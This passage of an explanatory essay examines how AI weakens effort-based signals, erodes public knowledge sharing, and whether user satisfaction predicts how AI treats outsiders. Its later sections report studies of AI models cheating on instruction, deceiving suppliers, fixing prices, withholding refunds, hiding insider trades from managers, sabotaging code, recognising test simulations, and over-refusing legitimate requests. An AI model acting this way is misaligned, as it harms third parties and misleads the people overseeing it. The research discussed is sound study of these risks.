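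Cui and colleagues studied the same website after it introduced a button that writes cover letters in April 2023. Only members on the more expensive plans could use it, so the researchers compared them with everyone else across 5.8 million bids. Access to the button made letters more tailored and raised the chance of a reply from an employer by 5.2%, though the increase in replies did not hold up in further checks. The correlation between tailoring and replies fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the button, so people who still wrote their own letters benefited less from tailoring them.

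Employers turned instead to workers' reputation scores on the site, and the correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues note that this may favour established workers over newcomers, who have no record. They found no change in total hiring or wages, which fits the example of the 100 jobs but not the fall in wages that Galdin and Silbert simulated. Both results can be right, because the signal on the site weakened but did not disappear, and the data cover less than five months after the launch.

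Employers may still learn something from a letter. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations, because the improvements were in standard passages that recruiters care less about. Recruiters who learned about the use of AI placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. That helps applicants who write without AI only if recruiters can identify their letters, and on Freelancer.com employers could not see who had used the AI writing button.

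*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, clients on Upwork, another website for freelancers, chose workers based less on skills and experience and more on price in kinds of work exposed to AI. This could be because signals of workers' ability became weaker, or because AI narrowed the real differences between workers, so clients lose little by picking the cheapest.

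### Courts and grant agencies

Courts also rely on written work as a sign of effort. A brief full of precise citations used to be fair evidence that a lawyer had looked up the cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Because they had skipped the research, the airline's lawyers and the court spent time searching for decisions that did not exist.

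Grants are closer to the example of the 100 jobs, since a fixed budget pays for a limited number of projects. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, said researchers had submitted large numbers of applications, some of which AI may have written. One had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The agency limited each lead researcher to six applications a year.

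A limit of this kind can work well. If each of the 1,000 job applicants could send only ten letters, employers would go back to reading for five hours, and applicants who used AI would finish in 75 minutes. But the letters would be no more informative than before. A limit can also favour people with money. Freelancer.com also limits bids, but free members get six a month, while subscribers to its $8.95 plan get 100 and the button that writes the letters.

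## Effects on shared knowledge

Employers used to learn something from an application letter because it took effort to write. Public reference sites also depended on effort. A programmer who got stuck had to post the problem publicly, and whoever solved it left the answer for others. AI gives people less reason to do this, and it can also make their work more alike and harder to find among unchecked text. But some AI output adds to knowledge that everyone can use.

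### Private answers in place of public ones

Someone who asks a chatbot why a program crashes gets an answer in seconds and probably rates it highly. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, the exchange would have stayed online for anyone with the same problem. The rating reflects the benefit to the person who asked but not the loss to later readers who find nothing.

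del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated how many posts ChatGPT displaced. They compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT, and two were mathematics sites, because ChatGPT was then bad at maths. Six months after its release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. ChatGPT probably took some posts from the comparison sites as well, so the true effect may have been larger. Novices and experts cut back by similar amounts, and readers' votes on the remaining posts barely changed, so the missing posts were not just the bad ones.

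New questions on Stack Overflow have almost stopped. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 969 in September 2026.

AI is not the only possible cause, because the monthly count had already nearly halved in under nine years, from 207,169 in March 2014. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* cites a lack of new features and strict moderators, who closed many newcomers' questions. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) mentions research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, ignored or given negative scores without explanation. Moderation may explain much of the first fall, but it does not explain a further 99% fall in less than four years well. Three of the four comparison sites also belong to Stack Overflow's network and work in much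 the same way. But that comparison ended in May 2023, and it would be hard to repeat now that AI is good at mathematics too, so nobody knows exactly how much of the later fall AI caused.

Advanced questions on Stack Overflow also appear to have declined, which weakens the hopeful view that chatbots took over only the easy ones. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that basic questions about Python programming fell from about 33% of the total to 7% in the three years after ChatGPT's release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. But the total was shrinking. If these shares hold for the whole site, Stack Overflow received about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and only about 2,200 in December 2025. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that questions combining topics in new ways at first rose by about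 1,672 a month, but by September 2026 the whole site was getting fewer questions than that each month.

The people best able to answer questions may also be leaving online communities. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors over 17 months. Contributors with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate during the study.

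Some of this knowledge may have moved elsewhere. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found no comparable decline on Reddit, where people go more for company. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, suggest that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis. Stack Overflow replied, as quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), that people still use its knowledge but reach it through AI tools. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of developers said they visited the site less for simple questions, and 16% said they visited more to check the sources of AI answers.

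That reply works for the existing archive, but not for a bug that first appeared this year. If someone solves it in a private chat, the solution reaches other people only if the AI company trains on the chat, and then only through that company's product. The discussion does not seem to have moved to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, either. *Coding Alone?*, a 2026 study, found that developers' output there had become less closely tied to taking part in public reviews and comments.

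The evidence about Wikipedia is weaker. Pew Research Center cites a Wikimedia Foundation estimate that human page views in 2025 were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. According to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*, the fall appeared only after the Foundation discovered bots posing as people and revised its counts from April 2025. If such bots also inflated the 2024 figures, the real fall was smaller. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the Foundation worries fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers and donors, while AI crawlers add to its costs. That may happen, but the drop in page views doesn't show that people are contributing less.

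There is better evidence that AI summaries keep people from visiting the sites they draw on. PPC Land describes a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users. Google's AI summaries cut clicks to other websites by 39.8% when they appeared, and did not improve users' ratings of their experience. Google argues that people who do click through from its AI features are more interested in what they find.

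### Better ideas, but fewer of them

AI can also narrow shared knowledge even when people keep publishing. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4 and some without. Another 600 people rated the stories. Those by writers who could ask for up to five AI ideas scored about 8% higher for novelty, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another, which someone who read only a few of them could easily miss.

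Similarity does the most damage when a group needs just one idea to work. Suppose 20 research teams are looking for a treatment for the same disease, and each has a different idea with a 5% chance of working. A chatbot recommends the same approach, which has a 10% chance of working, to every team that asks.

| Teams using the chatbot | Chance of success for each of them | Chance that at least one of the 20 teams succeeds |
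|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64% |
| One | 10% | 66% |
| Ten | 10% | 46% |
| All 20 | 10% | 10% |

Every team that uses the chatbot doubles its chance of success, so it has good reason to rate the help highly. An A/B test on half the teams would also show a doubling. But once all 20 teams use it, they all test the same approach, and the patients' chance of getting a treatment falls from 64% to 10%. If the chatbot instead spread the teams over ten different approaches, each with a 10% chance of success, the patients' chance would be 65%.

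Using several companies' chatbots would help only if they suggested different things. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers were versions of "time is a river".

Training models on people's approval may be part of the reason essays written with AI are more alike. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Padmakumar and He compared essays people wrote without help, with GPT-3, and with a model trained on human feedback. Essays written with the feedback-trained model were more alike than those written without help, but essays written with GPT-3, which had no such training, were not. The study tested only one pair of models, and both are now very old.

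Science shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2026, covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, receive nearly five times as many citations and become project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But their work prompts less follow-on research, and its range of topics is about 5% narrower because it concentrates in areas with plenty of data.

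Ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner, so AI may not have caused all of these career gains. The narrowing is small, and most of the papers are older than chatbots. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also found that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited, though this depends on how scientists use it. This is compatible with the narrowing, because a paper can be very different from anything published before and still resemble many others from the same year, just as the chatbot's approach may be new to all 20 teams.

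### Unchecked text

Unchecked text now takes almost no effort to produce. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* argues that filler text, such as pages written only to rank well in search engines, can crowd out human writing. Researchers have several measurements of how common such text is, but far fewer of how it affects readers.

In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, reported about 100 invented citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They appeared in roughly 50 of the 4,841 papers it scanned, or about 1%. The organisers replied that a false reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's findings. That is fair, but anyone who looks for the source wastes time, and other authors may copy the reference without checking it.

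NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had found 1,271 AI-generated news sites by May 2025, but this count doesn't measure how many people read them. The marketing firm Graphite estimated that AI wrote about half of new English-language web articles in late 2024, but only 14% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results. The typical reader therefore sees much less AI text than its share of new articles suggests.

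In an experiment with 8,221 Americans, Goldstein and colleagues (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024) found that 24.4% of people who read nothing agreed with a propaganda article's main claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read an article by GPT-3 and 47.4% of those who read real propaganda from covert campaigns. AI propaganda is therefore persuasive once someone reads it, but the researchers supplied the readers, whereas a real campaign has to find them. If a campaign publishes 1,000 such articles and each gets ten new readers, it persuades about 1,900 people, provided the effect lasts. With 10,000 new readers per article, the same 1,000 articles would persuade about 1.9 million.

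### The knowledge-collapse model

If people stop adding to public knowledge, AI's advice may eventually become less useful too. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how this could happen. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms.

In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. Knowing a patient's symptoms, for example, is worthless without understanding the disease. A doctor who works hard on a case learns about the patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. The doctor benefits only from learning about the patient, so the contribution to general knowledge is an externality. General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes, so it needs constant renewal. AI supplies advice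 only about the particular case.

In the simplest version, a person's payoff is

payoff = P(X) × P(Y) − cost of effort

X is the precision of general knowledge, Y is the precision of what the person knows about the case, and P is the chance of judging closely enough. Both the person's effort and the AI's accuracy raise Y. When the AI is very accurate, extra effort adds little to P(Y), so people put in less. They then produce less new general knowledge, which lowers X. As P(X) falls, effort becomes less worthwhile for everybody, and people cut back again.

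A more accurate AI helps each user at the time, and each would presumably rate it highly. The loss of shared knowledge falls on later users, so an A/B test would miss it.

General knowledge can shrink to nothing and stay there only if the elasticity of effort is above 4. This elasticity measures how strongly people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. The condition is demanding, because even at an elasticity of 4, halving the reward for extra effort would cut effort to a sixteenth (½⁴).

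The threshold is an elasticity of 4 because of how the model behaves when little general knowledge is left. Suppose X falls to a hundredth of an already low level. In the model, the effort needed to maintain it falls with the square of X, to one ten-thousandth, while the reward for effort falls with the square root of X, to a tenth. With an elasticity of 4, people cut their effort to 0.1⁴, or one ten-thousandth, which is just enough to maintain X. With an elasticity of 3 they cut it only to one thousandth and knowledge recovers, while with an elasticity of 5 they cut it to one hundred-thousandth and knowledge keeps shrinking.

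When the elasticity is above 4, a society that starts with enough general knowledge can keep it as long as AI accuracy stays below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, general knowledge disappears whatever its starting level. When the elasticity is below 4, this collapse does not occur, but more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge. In both cases, under a further technical assumption, better AI lowers welfare once accuracy passes a certain level.

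Several things would prevent a collapse in the model. Professional standards, such as a minimum number of years in medical training, stop effort from falling too far. Better sharing of what people learn always raises welfare, though with sharply diminishing returns. A society that already shares knowledge widely would have to roughly square the number of people who pool their knowledge to double the AI accuracy it can withstand. It may also matter who does the pooling, since Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing specialised systems with a single global one makes people learn less well about at least one aspect of the world.

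The most drastic remedy is to make AI less accurate on purpose. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi think this is politically infeasible. Users would dislike it because they would immediately get worse advice.

Kallel and El Louadi's more basic objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, so the model shows only that a collapse is possible. People might also put the effort they save into harder problems and share what they learn. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model treats people in each period as identical and leaves out overlapping generations, so it has no older people to pass on what they know.

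Programming, the field with the clearest loss of public contributions, does not yet show the predicted decline in AI's usefulness. AI coding tools have improved enormously while Stack Overflow has emptied. One likely reason is that a computer can run code and show whether it works, so AI can learn without a person's answer. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to cover cases where AI can produce discoveries that a machine can check, such as formal proofs. In that extension, AI adds to general knowledge, and the stock of knowledge never falls to zero. Their warning therefore applies better to fields such as medicine, where checking an answer is slow and expensive.

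### What AI adds to shared knowledge

AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, in some cases with proofs that a computer has checked line by line. Once such a proof is public, anyone can build on it without using the AI system that found it. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and biologists can look them up for free. A developer's user-side metrics would record little of the benefit to people who use these results.

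These gains don't make up for every loss. A proof doesn't help a programmer whose software crashed after an update, and the 20 teams still need different ideas to test. But the gains do show that counting missing questions and visits measures only one side of AI's effect on shared knowledge.

Translation can bring existing knowledge to more people. Pew Research Center notes that Hindi is the world's third most spoken language, but that its Wikipedia ranks only 25th in page views. If volunteers check and publish good machine translations, Hindi speakers could read far more articles, even if they never use a chatbot. Unchecked translations can do damage. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that the volunteer who ran the Greenlandic Wikipedia asked for its closure after people who didn't speak the language had filled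 it with machine translations, many of them nonsense.

Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans talk to GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Other people benefit too if, for example, someone stops spreading a false rumour about a vaccine. But the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue against the belief. A developer who trains a chatbot on user ratings may end up with one that agrees with users' false beliefs instead.

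## Whether good treatment of the user predicts conduct toward outsiders

A developer that knows only that its users are satisfied may take this as a sign that its system also treats outsiders well. People often judge each other this way. Someone who is honest with friends is probably more honest than average with strangers too, because both depend on the same character. If AI systems have something like a general character, user ratings would be indirect evidence of how a system treats outsiders.

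### How much a satisfied user proves

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI systems harm outsiders, and that 90% of the other 800, or 720 systems, satisfy their users. What a developer can infer from user satisfaction then depends on how many of the 200 harmful systems also satisfy their users.

| Share of harmful systems that satisfy users | Risk of harm to outsiders if users are satisfied | Risk if users are dissatisfied |
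|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 11% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 14% | 50% |

In the 90% row, the risk stays at 20%, the same as before anyone looked at the ratings, so the developer learns nothing from them. The 95% row fits systems that please users partly by harming other people, and the 60% row fits systems whose faults hurt both users and other people.

Statisticians summarise such evidence with a likelihood ratio. Here it is the share of harmful systems that satisfy users divided by the share of harmless systems that do. Multiplying the original odds of harm by this ratio gives the odds for a system that satisfies users. If 60% of harmful systems and 90% of harmless ones satisfy users, the ratio is 60/90, and original odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% risk) fall to 1 to 6 (about 14%).

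User satisfaction can't lower the estimated risk much when most harmful systems also satisfy their users. For satisfaction to lower the risk from 20% to 5%, about four in five harmful systems would have to leave their users dissatisfied, and companies would probably have withdrawn most of those already. Dissatisfaction is rarer and can be much stronger evidence, as the 50% in the last row shows.

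### Reasons to expect a general character

The best evidence that conduct carries over comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one bad thing makes it behave badly elsewhere. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant put security flaws into a user's program without mentioning them. The trained model gave hostile answers to unrelated questions about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, which the original model did not do. When the users in the examples asked for insecure code to teach a class, training on the same code had no such effect. The bad behavior therefore seems to spread because of what the examples imply about the assistant, which in the first case was that it betrays the person it works for.

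This supports inferring bad conduct toward others from bad treatment of users. It gives weaker support for inferring good conduct from good treatment, since a model can learn to please users without learning to be good. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the spread as "broad (yet uneven)", and reports that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could be used to predict which questions it would later answer badly.

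Developers also try to train regard for outsiders directly. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude includes not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf among the standards of a good professional, and it generally ranks ethics above helpfulness. In the first version of its Model Spec, from 2024, OpenAI told models to consider benefits and harms to a broad range of people, including the general public. If careful developers train conduct toward both users and outsiders well, and careless ones train neither, models that satisfy users will also tend to treat outsiders well. But published rules only show what a developer intends, so the developer has to test conduct toward outsiders to know whether the training worked.

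### Reasons to expect the opposite

Users see what a system does for them and reward it, while outsiders usually neither see what it does nor rate it. Training on user ratings therefore corrects rudeness to the user far more reliably than it corrects a lie to a supplier, which the user may never see and may profit from.

Loyalty can also lead people to harm outsiders. Management researchers use the term "unethical pro-organisational behaviour" for conduct such as exaggerating a product's merits to customers to help one's employer. In two studies, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) found that employees who identified strongly with their organisation were more willing to do this if they also believed strongly in returning favours. An employer might rate such an employee highly. If AI systems behave similarly, harmful ones may satisfy their principals slightly more often than harmless ones,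 as in the 95% row.

### Cheating on someone else's behalf

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on this question. Most of the 13 experiments used a standard test of honesty, in which participants rolled a die in private ten times and reported each result. They earned one cent for reporting a one and up to six cents for reporting a six, so they could earn more by lying.

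In the first study, 597 people either reported their own die rolls or delegated the reports to a machine. Some delegators wrote a rule for each possible roll. Others chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. The rest set a dial between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
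|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for a machine | about 75% |
| Chose examples to train a machine | about 50% |
| Set the dial | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, regardless of the method offered, and their honesty rates were similar to those in the first study. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong, because people can profit from a lie without explicitly asking for one. A user may therefore like an agent partly because it doesn't ask how much to cheat.

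Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write plain-language instructions for both a human and an AI agent. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and could earn a bonus by following their instructions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that humans and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4 complied in 93% of cases and humans in 42%.

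A further study replaced the die with a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. A 35% tax on declared income went to the Red Cross, so the charity lost money when someone cheated. GPT-4 followed 61% of instructions to cheat fully, while humans followed 26%. People intended AI agents to declare slightly less income than human agents (82.9% against 85.0%), and their intentions did not clearly differ in the die-roll task. Most of the gap in cheating therefore came from how often the agents followed instructions to cheat.

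The same AI agent served both honest and dishonest users well by acting honestly for the first group and cheating for the second. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 die-roll tasks, users ask for full cheating in 100 of them, and users are satisfied whenever the agent does as they say. If the agent follows 96% of the honest instructions and responds to requests for cheating as GPT-4 did, it satisfies 957 users and cheats for 93 of them. If it follows the same share of honest instructions but responds to requests for cheating as the human participants did, it satisfies 906 users and cheats for 42, so the agent that satisfies more users cheats more than twice as often.

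Other models also followed most requests for full cheating in the die-roll task. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of them, and Llama 3.3 had the lowest rate, at 79%. Köbis and colleagues also tested three warnings: a general reminder that dishonesty and harm are unfair, a reminder that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. Each warning appeared either in the system's standing instructions or after the user's message. The ban worked best when placed after the user's message, but it still didn't always stop the cheating. This counts against the idea of a general character, because a model with a general disposition to be honest shouldn't need a specific rule against misreporting die rolls. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and a developer that trains a model on general principles may get better results than a researcher who adds one sentence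 to a prompt.

In a supplementary experiment, participants saw each agent's past die-roll reports before choosing an agent. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Users who can compare agents may therefore favour the ones that cheat for them. If so, a developer who releases the most popular version would release one that cheats.

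### Training on an audience's approval

Participants in the study by Köbis and colleagues asked for dishonesty. In El and Zou's simulated markets, small models became more dishonest without being asked, as a by-product of training on messages that buyers, voters or readers had preferred. El and Zou call this "Moloch's Bargain" and report, for example, that a 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation.

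The 6.3% gain is the trained model's margin above an even split, so it won about 56% of its contests with the untrained model. The rise is relative to a low starting rate. In the sales example, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product went from 2.28% to 2.60%. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements was far more common and rose from about 27% to 30% in one model.

The seller's gain was also a poor predictor of the size of the harm. After training only on winning pitches, one model won 50.1% of its contests, almost no gain, while its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. The other gained more, winning 56.3%, and its rate rose less, from 2.28% to 2.41%. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between gains and harm in eight of ten cases, but each case compares only one untrained model with two trained versions of it.

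### A year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has more recent results for much stronger models. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Its score is its final bank balance, a nearly pure measure of the principal's interest. The company also reads the models' emails and reasoning, so it can see how they treat suppliers, customers and rivals. This makes the benchmark one of the few sources of data on both how well a model serves its principal and how it treats outsiders.

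The figures for the September models come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

| Model | Average final balance | Lied to suppliers? | Other conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No | – |
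| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | Kept goods it had not paid for; sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Paid none of the hundreds of refunds customers requested |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | Lied to rivals; refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Not seen to | – |
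| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | Refused refunds; rejected collusion about 30 times |

The two models with no known lies to suppliers ranked first and sixth of seven by balance, so an owner who saw only the balances could not have picked them out. Seven models are too few to estimate a likelihood ratio, and the averages in the middle of the table are close enough that chance could change their order, but these results don't suggest that a good balance is a sign of honesty.

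In one run, Opus 5.5 was buying sodas at $1.35 each and told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give. The new supplier matched the false price. On an order of 1,000 sodas, that lie would save the owner $350 at the new supplier's expense. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so the lies it counts are not memory errors.

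Models also treated different outsiders differently. Opus 5.5 repeatedly refused to join cartels, which would have cost customers money, but withheld the same customers' refunds. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs, versus four of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8, but would not commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the misconduct rather than on how much harm it does. If good conduct toward one outsider doesn't reliably predict good conduct toward another, good conduct toward the user is unlikely to predict it better.

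Claude's conduct has not followed a steady trend. Futurism describes an earlier model that fixed prices with its rivals, steered them to expensive suppliers and later denied it. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and had dropped the other practices. It also earned less. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, which suggests that honesty need not reduce earnings, though these Claude models alone might suggest otherwise.

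One objection to reading much into these tests is that the prompt tells the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance, which some people compare to a game where bluffing is allowed. Critics of this comparison reply that players of such games have all agreed to bluffing, and that an honest agent would not lie to a supplier without clear permission. An owner who gave a real agent that instruction probably wouldn't mean for it to commit fraud, so the tests are still relevant to careless instructions.

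The second, more serious objection is that models increasingly recognise the simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the paper describing the test, and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customer complaints for exam questions. A model that thinks nobody is real may treat suppliers worse than it would in a real shop, or better if it thinks examiners are grading its conduct.

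### The insider-trading experiment

In a 2023 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, a model wronged both its principal and outsiders. GPT-4 played an investment manager under pressure to perform. It received an insider tip about a merger and traded on it, although it had been told that the company disapproved of such trades, then hid the reason from its manager. Insider trading harms the investors on the other side of the trade, who don't have the information. The manager would have seen a profitable trade and a plausible report, and might well have rated the agent highly.

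The manager would have been wrong to be satisfied, because the agent had lied to the manager and exposed the firm to prosecution. An agent can therefore get a high rating while treating both the user and outsiders badly. A developer that audited the reports for honesty would have been more likely to discover the trade than one that looked at ratings.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) disputes what the experiment reveals about the model. The prompt did not tell GPT-4 to lie, but it supplied most of a story about a trader under pressure, and the model may have just continued it. Changing the standing instructions from permissive to strongly discouraging also changed how often the model made the trade. This is a fair objection to saying that GPT-4 had a hidden aim of its own. It matters less to the people on the other side of a trade, who lose the same amount whatever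 the model's reasons. It also makes the result a poor guide to how often real agents would do this.

Later versions have had mixed results. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), models refused most of 149 insider-trading prompts. *When Agents Collude* (2026) keeps the original decision but varies the pressure in five ways, such as warning that regulators are watching. It also splits the job among three agents to test whether they will cooperate to make the trade and conceal the reason. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents newer cases in which leading models sabotaged code, which hurts the principal, or assisted fraud, which usually hurts someone else. These are case studies rather than rates, so they don't show whether the models most prone to sabotage are also the most prone to assisting fraud.

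### Tests of loyalty

Several new tests measure how faithfully an agent serves its principal when another party is involved, so they appear to provide data on how it treats both sides. For example, an agent in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) might sell a used car for someone who is asking $15,000 but would accept $12,000. The buyer presses for the lowest price, and the agent fails if it reveals the $12,000, gives in to pressure or hints that the seller is in a hurry. It also fails if it refuses reasonable requests from the seller. Li works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that handles phone disputes for customers.

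Nine of the 13 models failed in no more than about 20% of cases, and three failed in more than half. But these scores mostly measure harm to the principal. The main exception is the one category of six that covers other people's confidential information, such as the names of witnesses to an incident. An agent that invented a rival offer of $14,500 would keep the seller's secret and probably get a better price, so it could pass the car test while cheating the buyer. *Loyal Agents* (2026) has a similar gap. It trained small models to leak less of their principal's information and to resist manipulation. The training cut leaks by 31 to 44 percentage points in single exchanges, but the paper's definition of loyalty doesn't include honesty toward the other side.

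Li and Shi blame many of the failures on sycophancy toward whoever is speaking to the model, which complicates the case against carry-over. In an ordinary chat that person is the user, but in a negotiation it is the buyer. A model trained to please users might therefore be too generous to an outsider who talks to it directly. The same habit would not help people who are absent from the conversation, like the other person in the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied.

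*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) reports that, among 17 open-weight models, those that served their users more faithfully tended to be less intrusive, with a correlation of −0.67. Faithful service meant booking what the user wanted, protecting personal details, staying within the agent's authority and reporting truthfully. Intrusiveness was the number of unnecessary questions the agent asked the user. Because both measures concern the user, the correlation is not evidence of how the models treat outsiders.

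Liu says the test "has no counterparty". The agent deals with a scripted booking platform that tries to steer it, and there are no other customers who could lose a place or restaurant staff who could lose an evening's business. The correlation probably reflects competence, since a model that understands its instructions needs to ask less. Competent agents may well make fewer mistakes that harm strangers too, but Liu's data can't confirm this.

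### Inferences that hold up

The best reason to expect an agent that satisfies users to also treat outsiders well is that competence helps with both. This reasoning holds for accidents that harm both groups, but not when the user gains from the harm, as the owner did from the false soda price, because a more competent agent is then better at causing it.

Bad treatment of users can be a stronger signal of conduct toward outsiders, depending on the kind. A system that secretly sabotages its user's code or lies in its reports should make a developer worry about outsiders too. Betley and colleagues' results support this worry, and in the insider-trading experiment the same agent deceived its manager and cheated the market. Users would also dislike an agent that refuses too much, but its refusals don't suggest that it would cheat a stranger. In Li and Shi's fresh test cases, GPT-5 failed its principal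 93% of the time, and the models in its group failed almost entirely by refusing legitimate requests.

A low user rating can be a sign that an AI system treated outsiders well. In the tax game, a human agent who declared the full income against instructions disappointed the principal but sent the Red Cross the money it was due. If an AI system's ratings are high on honest requests and low on dishonest ones, it is probably treating outsiders better than a system with high ratings on both. The developer can see this pattern only by sorting ratings by what users asked for, because an average would rank the more honest system lower.

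## How outsiders' complaints reach a developer

The main objection to worrying about user-side metrics is that a developer might rely on outsiders to report the harms that user ratings mostly miss. People who are harmed can complain, sue, block the product, talk to journalists and vote for politicians who promise to regulate it. The developer then loses money or reputation, however high its user ratings are.

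OpenAI ended AkiraBot's access to its models in response to a security company's report, and X restricted Grok's undressing feature amid public outrage. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation after its agents intruded on other organisations' systems. User ratings did not prompt any of these changes.

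Blocking is a less useful signal. If enough people filter out an agent's emails, its sales fall and its owner notices, but the owner can respond by sending fewer emails or by getting past the filters, as AkiraBot's operator did.

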